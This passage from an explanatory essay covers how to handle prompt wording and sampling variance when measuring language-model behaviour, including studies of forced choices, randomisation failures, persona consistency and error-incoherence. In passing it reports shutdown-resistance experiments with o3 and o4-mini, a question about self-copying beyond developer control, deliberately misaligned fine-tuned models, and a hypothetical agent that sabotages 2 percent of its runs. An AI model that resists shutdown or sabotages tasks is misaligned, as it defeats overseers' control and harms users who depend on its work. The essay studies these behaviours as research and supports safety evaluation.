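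A claim about a type of wording covers wordings that nobody has tested, so its error bars should reflect that the tested ones are only a sample. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named the failure to do this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball and colleagues retell the thought experiment behind it. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each has found a difference between particular words and wrongly generalized it to all nouns and verbs.

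Suppose a researcher compares a language model's answers to five polite and five blunt wordings of a question, with 500 draws for each wording. Politeness has no effect, but the probability of yes varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 70 percent. Pooling the 2,500 draws in each group gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the difference between the groups. The real standard error is 6.5 points, because each group contains only five wordings. A test that uses the pooled figure and should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time will give one about 69 percent of the time, and more draws per wording will raise that rate.

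Psychologists have known of errors on this scale for decades. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments that used words as stimuli and found that false alarms could be at least ten times as frequent as intended in extreme cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the point beyond language in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). For instance, the photographs of faces in a study of prejudice are a sample of the faces the researchers could have used, but analyses seldom account for this.

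*AfriSyCo* shows how much the treatment of wordings can matter for language models. The 95 percent interval for the average effect of a confident assertion runs from 28.4 to 32.3 points if the three sets of wordings are assumed to be the only ones of interest, but from 20.7 to 42.0 when Awuni and colleagues also treat the sets as a sample. They regard the wider interval as only a rough check, since three sets are too few to represent all possible wordings.

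Sampling wordings also requires a population to sample from, and there is no list of all the ways to ask a question. Many researchers have a language model write the paraphrases, which gives them a sample of what that model would write. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o and offer two explanations for why most models performed well on its paraphrases. The models may be robust to paraphrase, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language or a style that language models handle well. If the second explanation is right, tests with model-written paraphrases will understate how much answers vary between real users.

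Requests from real users are a better source, as are versions that several people write independently. Someone still has to check that they mean the same thing. Awuni and colleagues had two native speakers of each language review 36 message templates, and the reviewers agreed in 29 cases on whether a template needed revision. Some drafts unintentionally changed the experimental condition, for example by implying that the option they named was wrong.

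### When a draw becomes context

Each sampled token joins the context for the next one, so a random draw early in an answer influences the rest in the same way as a change of prompt. This makes the distinction assumed so far, between the prompt that the researcher chooses and the answer that the sampler draws, less clear.

Suppose a user asks whether a small firm should move its records to a new system. The model's reply opens with the costs 60 percent of the time and with the benefits 40 percent of the time. After an opening about costs, it recommends the move with probability 0.2, and after one about benefits, with probability 0.9. The overall probability of a yes is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, and the variance of the answer is 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25. This splits into two parts:

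| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which opening the sampler draws | 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.118 | 47% |
| What follows the opening | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.132 | 53% |

For someone studying the user's question, both parts are sampling noise. Suppose a researcher instead writes one of the two openings into each reply, in the same 60 to 40 proportion, and has the model continue from there. The openings are now part of the prompt, so the first 47 percent becomes between-prompt variance. The model's probabilities are the same as before, but the researcher starts sampling later in the text.

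Something similar may have happened in the shutdown experiments, if Graham and colleagues are right that the same model resolved the ambiguity differently in different samples. Once the model has interpreted its instructions one way, its later steps may follow predictably from that interpretation. If so, a researcher who restarted the run from that point would find a stable tendency, even though the original prompt gave divided results.

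A researcher can easily move the boundary by accident in a conversation. Suppose the reply about the firm's records happened to open with the costs, and the researcher keeps that opening and samples 1,000 continuations. The estimated probability of a yes will be about 20 percent, with a standard error of only 1.3 points. This estimate is accurate for replies that start with that opening, but 28 points too low for all replies to the user's question.

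## What does a stable division of answers say about the model?

Suppose a researcher asks a yes-or-no question in many wordings, draws plenty of answers to each, and finds that the model says yes 70 percent of the time on every wording. The imaginary model A behaves like this. Each answer is random, but the 70/30 split belongs to the policy and will turn up again whenever someone repeats the experiment. What the split says about the model depends on its cause, and several very different causes can produce the same numbers. Each predicts a different response to some change in the experiment:

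| Possible cause | What the researcher changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference between the answers | Adds a "no preference" option | Most answers move to the new option |
| An ambiguous question | States which meaning applies | Answers become nearly unanimous, in a direction that depends on the meaning |
| Uncertainty about the right answer | Supplies relevant evidence | The split follows the evidence |
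| Several incompatible positions | Asks for reasons and puts related questions in the same conversation | Each conversation hangs together, but different conversations contradict each other |
| Randomising on request | Changes the odds in the prompt | The split follows the odds |

### Indifference

A model that has to name one of two options will name one even if it has no preference. Weak influences, such as associations with a word, then determine the split. For one-token answers, a gap of only 0.85 between the two logits produces a 70/30 split.

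Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models make thousands of choices between two options and reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this finding depended on the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, in both orders and three times each, at temperature 1. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it answered "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score.

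The ranking disappeared when the model could answer "no preference", as we would expect if it were indifferent. But training may also have taught GPT-4o that this is the proper answer to questions about human lives, without removing a lean that shows when the option is missing. The forced choices are a fair guide to what the model does when it has to choose, but much weaker evidence that it has a ranking of nationalities that would affect its behaviour elsewhere.

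A model can split its answers very unevenly even when it is nearly indifferent between them. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick between pairs of words with equal probability, and it strongly favoured "sun" over "moon". When they asked for the first-listed word 49 percent of the time instead of 50, the model never chose that word, even when it was "sun", which reversed what had looked like a strong preference.

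Another test is to improve the less popular option slightly. If a model picks A over B in 70 percent of draws and is close to indifferent, a slightly better B should be picked in most draws. The test assumes that the model responds sensibly to improvements, and it may not. Graham and colleagues cite work by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) in which models that had picked one option often failed to pick an improved version of it.

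### Ambiguity and uncertainty

Rewording a question doesn't help if every wording has the same ambiguity. Suppose a model says that a tomato is a fruit in 70 percent of draws and a vegetable in 30 percent, however the researcher phrases the question. Adding "in botany" might make nearly all the answers "fruit", and adding "in cooking" might make them "vegetable". If so, the original split would reflect how often the model interprets the question each way, not uncertainty about tomatoes. In the shutdown experiments, clearer instructions similarly removed the resistance of o3 and o4-mini.

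The researcher can also have the model restate the question before it answers. If the restatements divide 70/30 and almost completely predict the answers, the split in the answers is probably caused by ambiguity in the question.

Uncertainty about a fact looks the same in the counts, but resolving it should take evidence rather than a clearer question. If the model lacks the information to tell which of two minor rivers is longer, putting their lengths in the prompt should end the split. When questions have right answers, the researcher can also collect many on which the model splits about 70/30. If the splits track the model's knowledge, the majority answer should be right on roughly 70 percent of them. Semantic entropy relies on a looser version of this link, using varied answers as a warning of error. Questions about values can't be checked this way because nobody can mark the answers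 right or wrong.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate uncertainty from inconsistency. Model A is uncertain but consistent, because its answers divide in the same way on every wording, while model B is certain on each wording but inconsistent between them. Scherrer and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to moral questions and, according to Graham and colleagues' summary, found that models were mostly consistent when the scenario was unambiguous. That fits the idea that much of the division in other scenarios comes from the dilemmas themselves.

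Models are less consistent across formats in surveys of values. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 opinion questions at temperature zero, and reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A split that survives such changes may be more robust than many published results on models' values.

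### Incompatible positions

In their main study, Graham and colleagues tried to exclude ambiguity and indifference by writing 175 short questions that each had one clear meaning and either high stakes or one kind of answer that was plainly better. In one, a user who has had four beers in two hours wants to hear that a ten-minute drive home is fine. Others ask what tools the model has, or what it would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. The models answered in their own words, so they could say they had no preference, and a model that said this every time counted as having a single position.

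The researchers drew 20 answers to each question. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups, separating two answers if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. The researchers measured the spread as the entropy of the distribution of answers across groups. If 19 answers fall in one group and one falls in another, the entropy is 0.20 nats.

The 16 commercial models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged about 0.06 nats of entropy. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. The version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions. When the researchers asked it to describe itself, its 20 answers contained five incompatible identities, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

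A model can take incompatible positions without having distinct personas. Another version of GPT-4.1, trained on answers that were each harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often identifies itself as Hitler. Earlier work described it as adopting a Hitler persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" They conclude that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context and isn't playing one coherent character.

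A real persona should stay consistent throughout a conversation. Suppose a model answers yes to each of two related questions 70 percent of the time, and both yeses fit one persona while both noes fit another. If the questions are asked in separate conversations, the answers will match 58 percent of the time. If they are asked in the same conversation and the model keeps to one persona, the answers will always match. But they may also match because the model copies its first answer, so questions whose answers don't obviously follow from one another make a better test.

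Studies of models deliberately trained to misbehave usually report how often a model gives harmful answers. A rate of 30 percent could come from a harmful persona that takes over in three conversations out of ten, or from a mix of harmful and harmless answers within every conversation. Only the first kind of model is much use as a stand-in for an AI system with a settled harmful aim.

The gap between 0.06 and 0.89 nats is far larger than the judge model's errors. Its entropy estimate for a given set of answers typically varied by 0.04 nats between passes, and it sorted 87 artificial sets of answers correctly. But the second judge was another Claude model, so the two may share some biases. The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Graham and colleagues decided which answers were clearly better, and they acknowledge that their judgement largely matches what commercial developers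 train models to say. Lost ability may also explain part of the insecure-code model's score, since its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94 to 78 percent. The Hitler-trained model lost no ability, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models lack the intentions that would determine what their words mean. If they are right, a model has no position to contradict. This objection does not affect the test by Graham and colleagues, which depends only on whether some agent could sincerely give both answers.

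### Randomising on request

Even when a prompt asks for a random choice, recent tests suggest that a 70/30 split seldom comes from the model following that instruction, because most models can't choose at random when asked. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered only B.

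Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and varied that probability across its whole range. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever answered "1" when the requested probability was below one half, and nearly always did when it was above. Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum, made essentially no difference. The other seven models also switched abruptly from "0" to "1" as the requested probability rose.

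When the possible outcomes are equally likely, a model can't favor the likelier one, so its other preferences show. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered heads in 85 percent of coin flips. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent of calls.

A model's answers can match one set of requested odds by accident. When Jang and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B for a 70/30 split, it came within 2 percentage points, but it was 41 points off when they asked for a fair coin. A researcher therefore has to vary the odds before concluding that a model is randomising.

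These failures come from the model's probabilities, not the sampler. For some of the requests to GPT-4o, the top two logits were 14 apart, so a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. Their best fix without training removed only 19 percent of the error across their tests.

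The models interpret the request correctly. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single reply, the average error was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for sampled answers. Error is measured as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. Gu and colleagues found that leading models could convert random numbers supplied in the prompt into draws from a requested distribution. Without such numbers, a model would have to give heads exactly the right probability at the right token.

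Models get closer to a requested distribution when they can use code or step-by-step arithmetic. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right distribution when told to write code for it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that takes a model through several steps of arithmetic without outside tools. This prompt gave the closest match of the methods tested in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution.

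Asking for many outcomes in one reply also brings the average closer to the requested odds, but the outcomes aren't independent. Yang and Zhang requested ten outcomes, each with a 15 percent chance of being "1". Independent draws would give exactly one "1" in about 35 percent of such replies. Most of the models did so far more often, as though later choices corrected for earlier ones.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to 448 tasks, which include standard distributions, short random programs and descriptions of chance events. A model passes a task if a statistical test can't distinguish 100 of its answers from real samples. The threshold is lenient enough that a correct sampler always passes. GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5 percent, while the tiny Qwen-3.5-2B passed 18 percent. No model passed more than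 40 percent. The main runs had reasoning switched off, and switching it on helped somewhat.

The problem affects studies that use a language model in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people and had it answer the same question as the same person 50 times. For 57 percent of person-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. Pooled over 100 imaginary people, the answers had an average error of 0.46 against real American survey results. Asking the model once for the whole distribution of opinion, with no imaginary people, gave an error of 0.22.

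Jang and colleagues also varied the phrasing and the order of the options on every call, which reduced the error of the pooled answers by 21 percent. This replaces the missing sampling noise with variation between prompts. The resulting population is more realistic, but its spread depends partly on which phrasings the researcher includes.

### Systematic and variable errors

When a question has a right answer, a split can also show whether a model's mistakes are systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, divide a model's error on each question into two parts:

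Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The simplest version uses squared errors on a yes-or-no question. If the right answer is yes and the model outputs yes with probability 0.7, the average squared error is 0.3. Bias accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 and variance for 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7. Hägele and colleagues' main analysis instead uses a measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and they report similar patterns from both.

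Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family to learn how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. Errors would be mostly bias if a system consistently pursued the wrong goal, and mostly variance if it failed unpredictably. The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions (GPQA and MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, normally with at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, each sample also used a different random set of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes some effect of the prompt as well as sampling noise.

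On every task, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. When asked one open-ended question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models had more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

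Longer reasoning may not be the cause of higher error-incoherence, because harder questions take longer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. But a model may write more because an attempt has gone wrong. Raising the reasoning budget, which changes the length directly, slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore seems more likely to be a sign of error-incoherence than a cause of it.

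Graham and colleagues object to the measure itself. Its main form counts all of a question's error as variance whenever the model's most common answer is correct. They ran invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question through the published code.

Over a whole test, incoherence is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's usual choice, divided by the number of wrong answers. A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score, 1.0. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and is right once is equally predictable but scores 0.125, because one answer departs from its usual choice and eight are wrong. A model that leans slightly towards the right answer, with four right answers and the wrong ones split three and two, scores 0.997, which is higher than the 0.940 for a model that picks each option equally often.

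The score can therefore rise as a model becomes both more accurate and more consistent. Suppose a weak model answers ten questions ten times each. On five questions it always gives the same wrong answer, and on the other five it is right seven times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 15 times and is wrong 65 times, so its score is 15/65, or 0.23. A stronger model is right nine times out of ten on every question. It departs from its usual answer ten times and is wrong ten times, so its score is 10/10, or 1. The same is true when the score uses squared errors. In the yes-or-no example, error-incoherence always equals the model's accuracy.

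Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for three families of open models, using the fifth of MMLU questions on which the models reasoned longest. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Four other measures, including the entropy of the answers and how often two samples disagree, were lower for the largest model in all three families. The objection is weaker against the finding that error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning. Accuracy falls on the questions that take longer, so growing accuracy can't explain the rise.

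Hägele and colleagues don't seem to have responded publicly to this calculation, but they had already responded to earlier criticism. The original paper called its measure "incoherence", and *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that this invited confusion with the everyday meaning. Its author then suggested a narrower label, "cross-sample error-consistency", according to *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability*, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. Hägele and colleagues also state in the revision that a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher score. On that reading, the score of 1 in the example is correct because the model's one mistake doesn't form a pattern, but the score isn't evidence that the model as a whole is incoherent.

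### Training sets the spread

The sampler supplies the randomness, but the model's probabilities determine how much the answers vary. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance is 0.21 when the probability of yes is 0.7 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The amount of sampling noise at a given temperature is therefore a property of the model, and training changes it.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, tends to reduce the spread of answers because it normally scores each one separately. If yes scores 1 and no scores 0, a model that answers yes with probability p scores p on average, so the best policy is to always answer yes. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a standard penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of yes by exp(1/β). From a 70/30 start with β = 0.5, the odds rise from 2.3 to 17, and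 the model answers yes about 95 percent of the time.

Jang and colleagues tracked this in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The average error on requests for random choices was 0.24 after the initial training on text. It rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on comparisons between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5 that was trained further on code, but not on following instructions, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the chat model. In another test, the researchers added only part of the change in weights from instruction training. The larger the part, the more probability the model put on its most likely answer.

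Reasoning models lose variety too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces three lines of training in the newer Olmo 3 family and finds that the loss is in the weights and isn't caused by writing a reasoning trace before the answer.

Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning can narrow a model's policy. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists several explanations, including the limits that common algorithms place on each update and the model's architecture, and adds its own, that variance builds up over a long training run. Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the policy. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common algorithm reduced the entropy of Qwen-3-8B on one set of tasks, but entropy rose rapidly after the researchers corrected some numerical details.

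Training can even aim at a particular split. Arabi and colleagues reward an answer according to how rare it is among other answers to the same prompt:

reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 70/30 and the model gives nine yeses and two noes. For each yes, eight of the other ten answers are yeses, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.2. For each no, one of the other ten is a no, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4. Training then makes noes more common until the shares match the target. With this method, the probability of heads for the coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time fell from 67.8 to 4.1 percent. That is still about eight times the target, but the model also improved on kinds of distribution that weren't in its training.

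A model trained in this way would have a tendency that no single answer could show. One "no" could come from a model that always says no or from one that says it 30 percent of the time. The same is true of unintended tendencies. If an agent sabotages its task in 2 percent of runs under every reasonable wording, the transcript of one such run may look like an accident, and nearly all of the error will count as variance. But the 2 percent rate is as stable as any other feature of the policy, and the agent would sabotage about 2,000 of every 100,000 runs.

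Changes in a rate need to be interpreted as carefully as the rate itself. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers and a model gives the harmful one 2 percent of the time. New training then multiplies every gap between logits by 1.5. The odds against the harmful answer rise from 49 to 1 to about 343 to 1, so its probability falls to 0.3 percent. The order of the answers hasn't changed, and a user who raises the temperature from 1 to 1.5 will get the old 2 percent back. Training that lowered only the harmful answer's logit could produce the same drop, and with two answers, no choice of temperature would distinguish the two changes. Answers to harmless questions would distinguish them, because stretching every gap turns a 70/30 split into 78/22, while a change confined to the harmful answer leaves it at 70/30.
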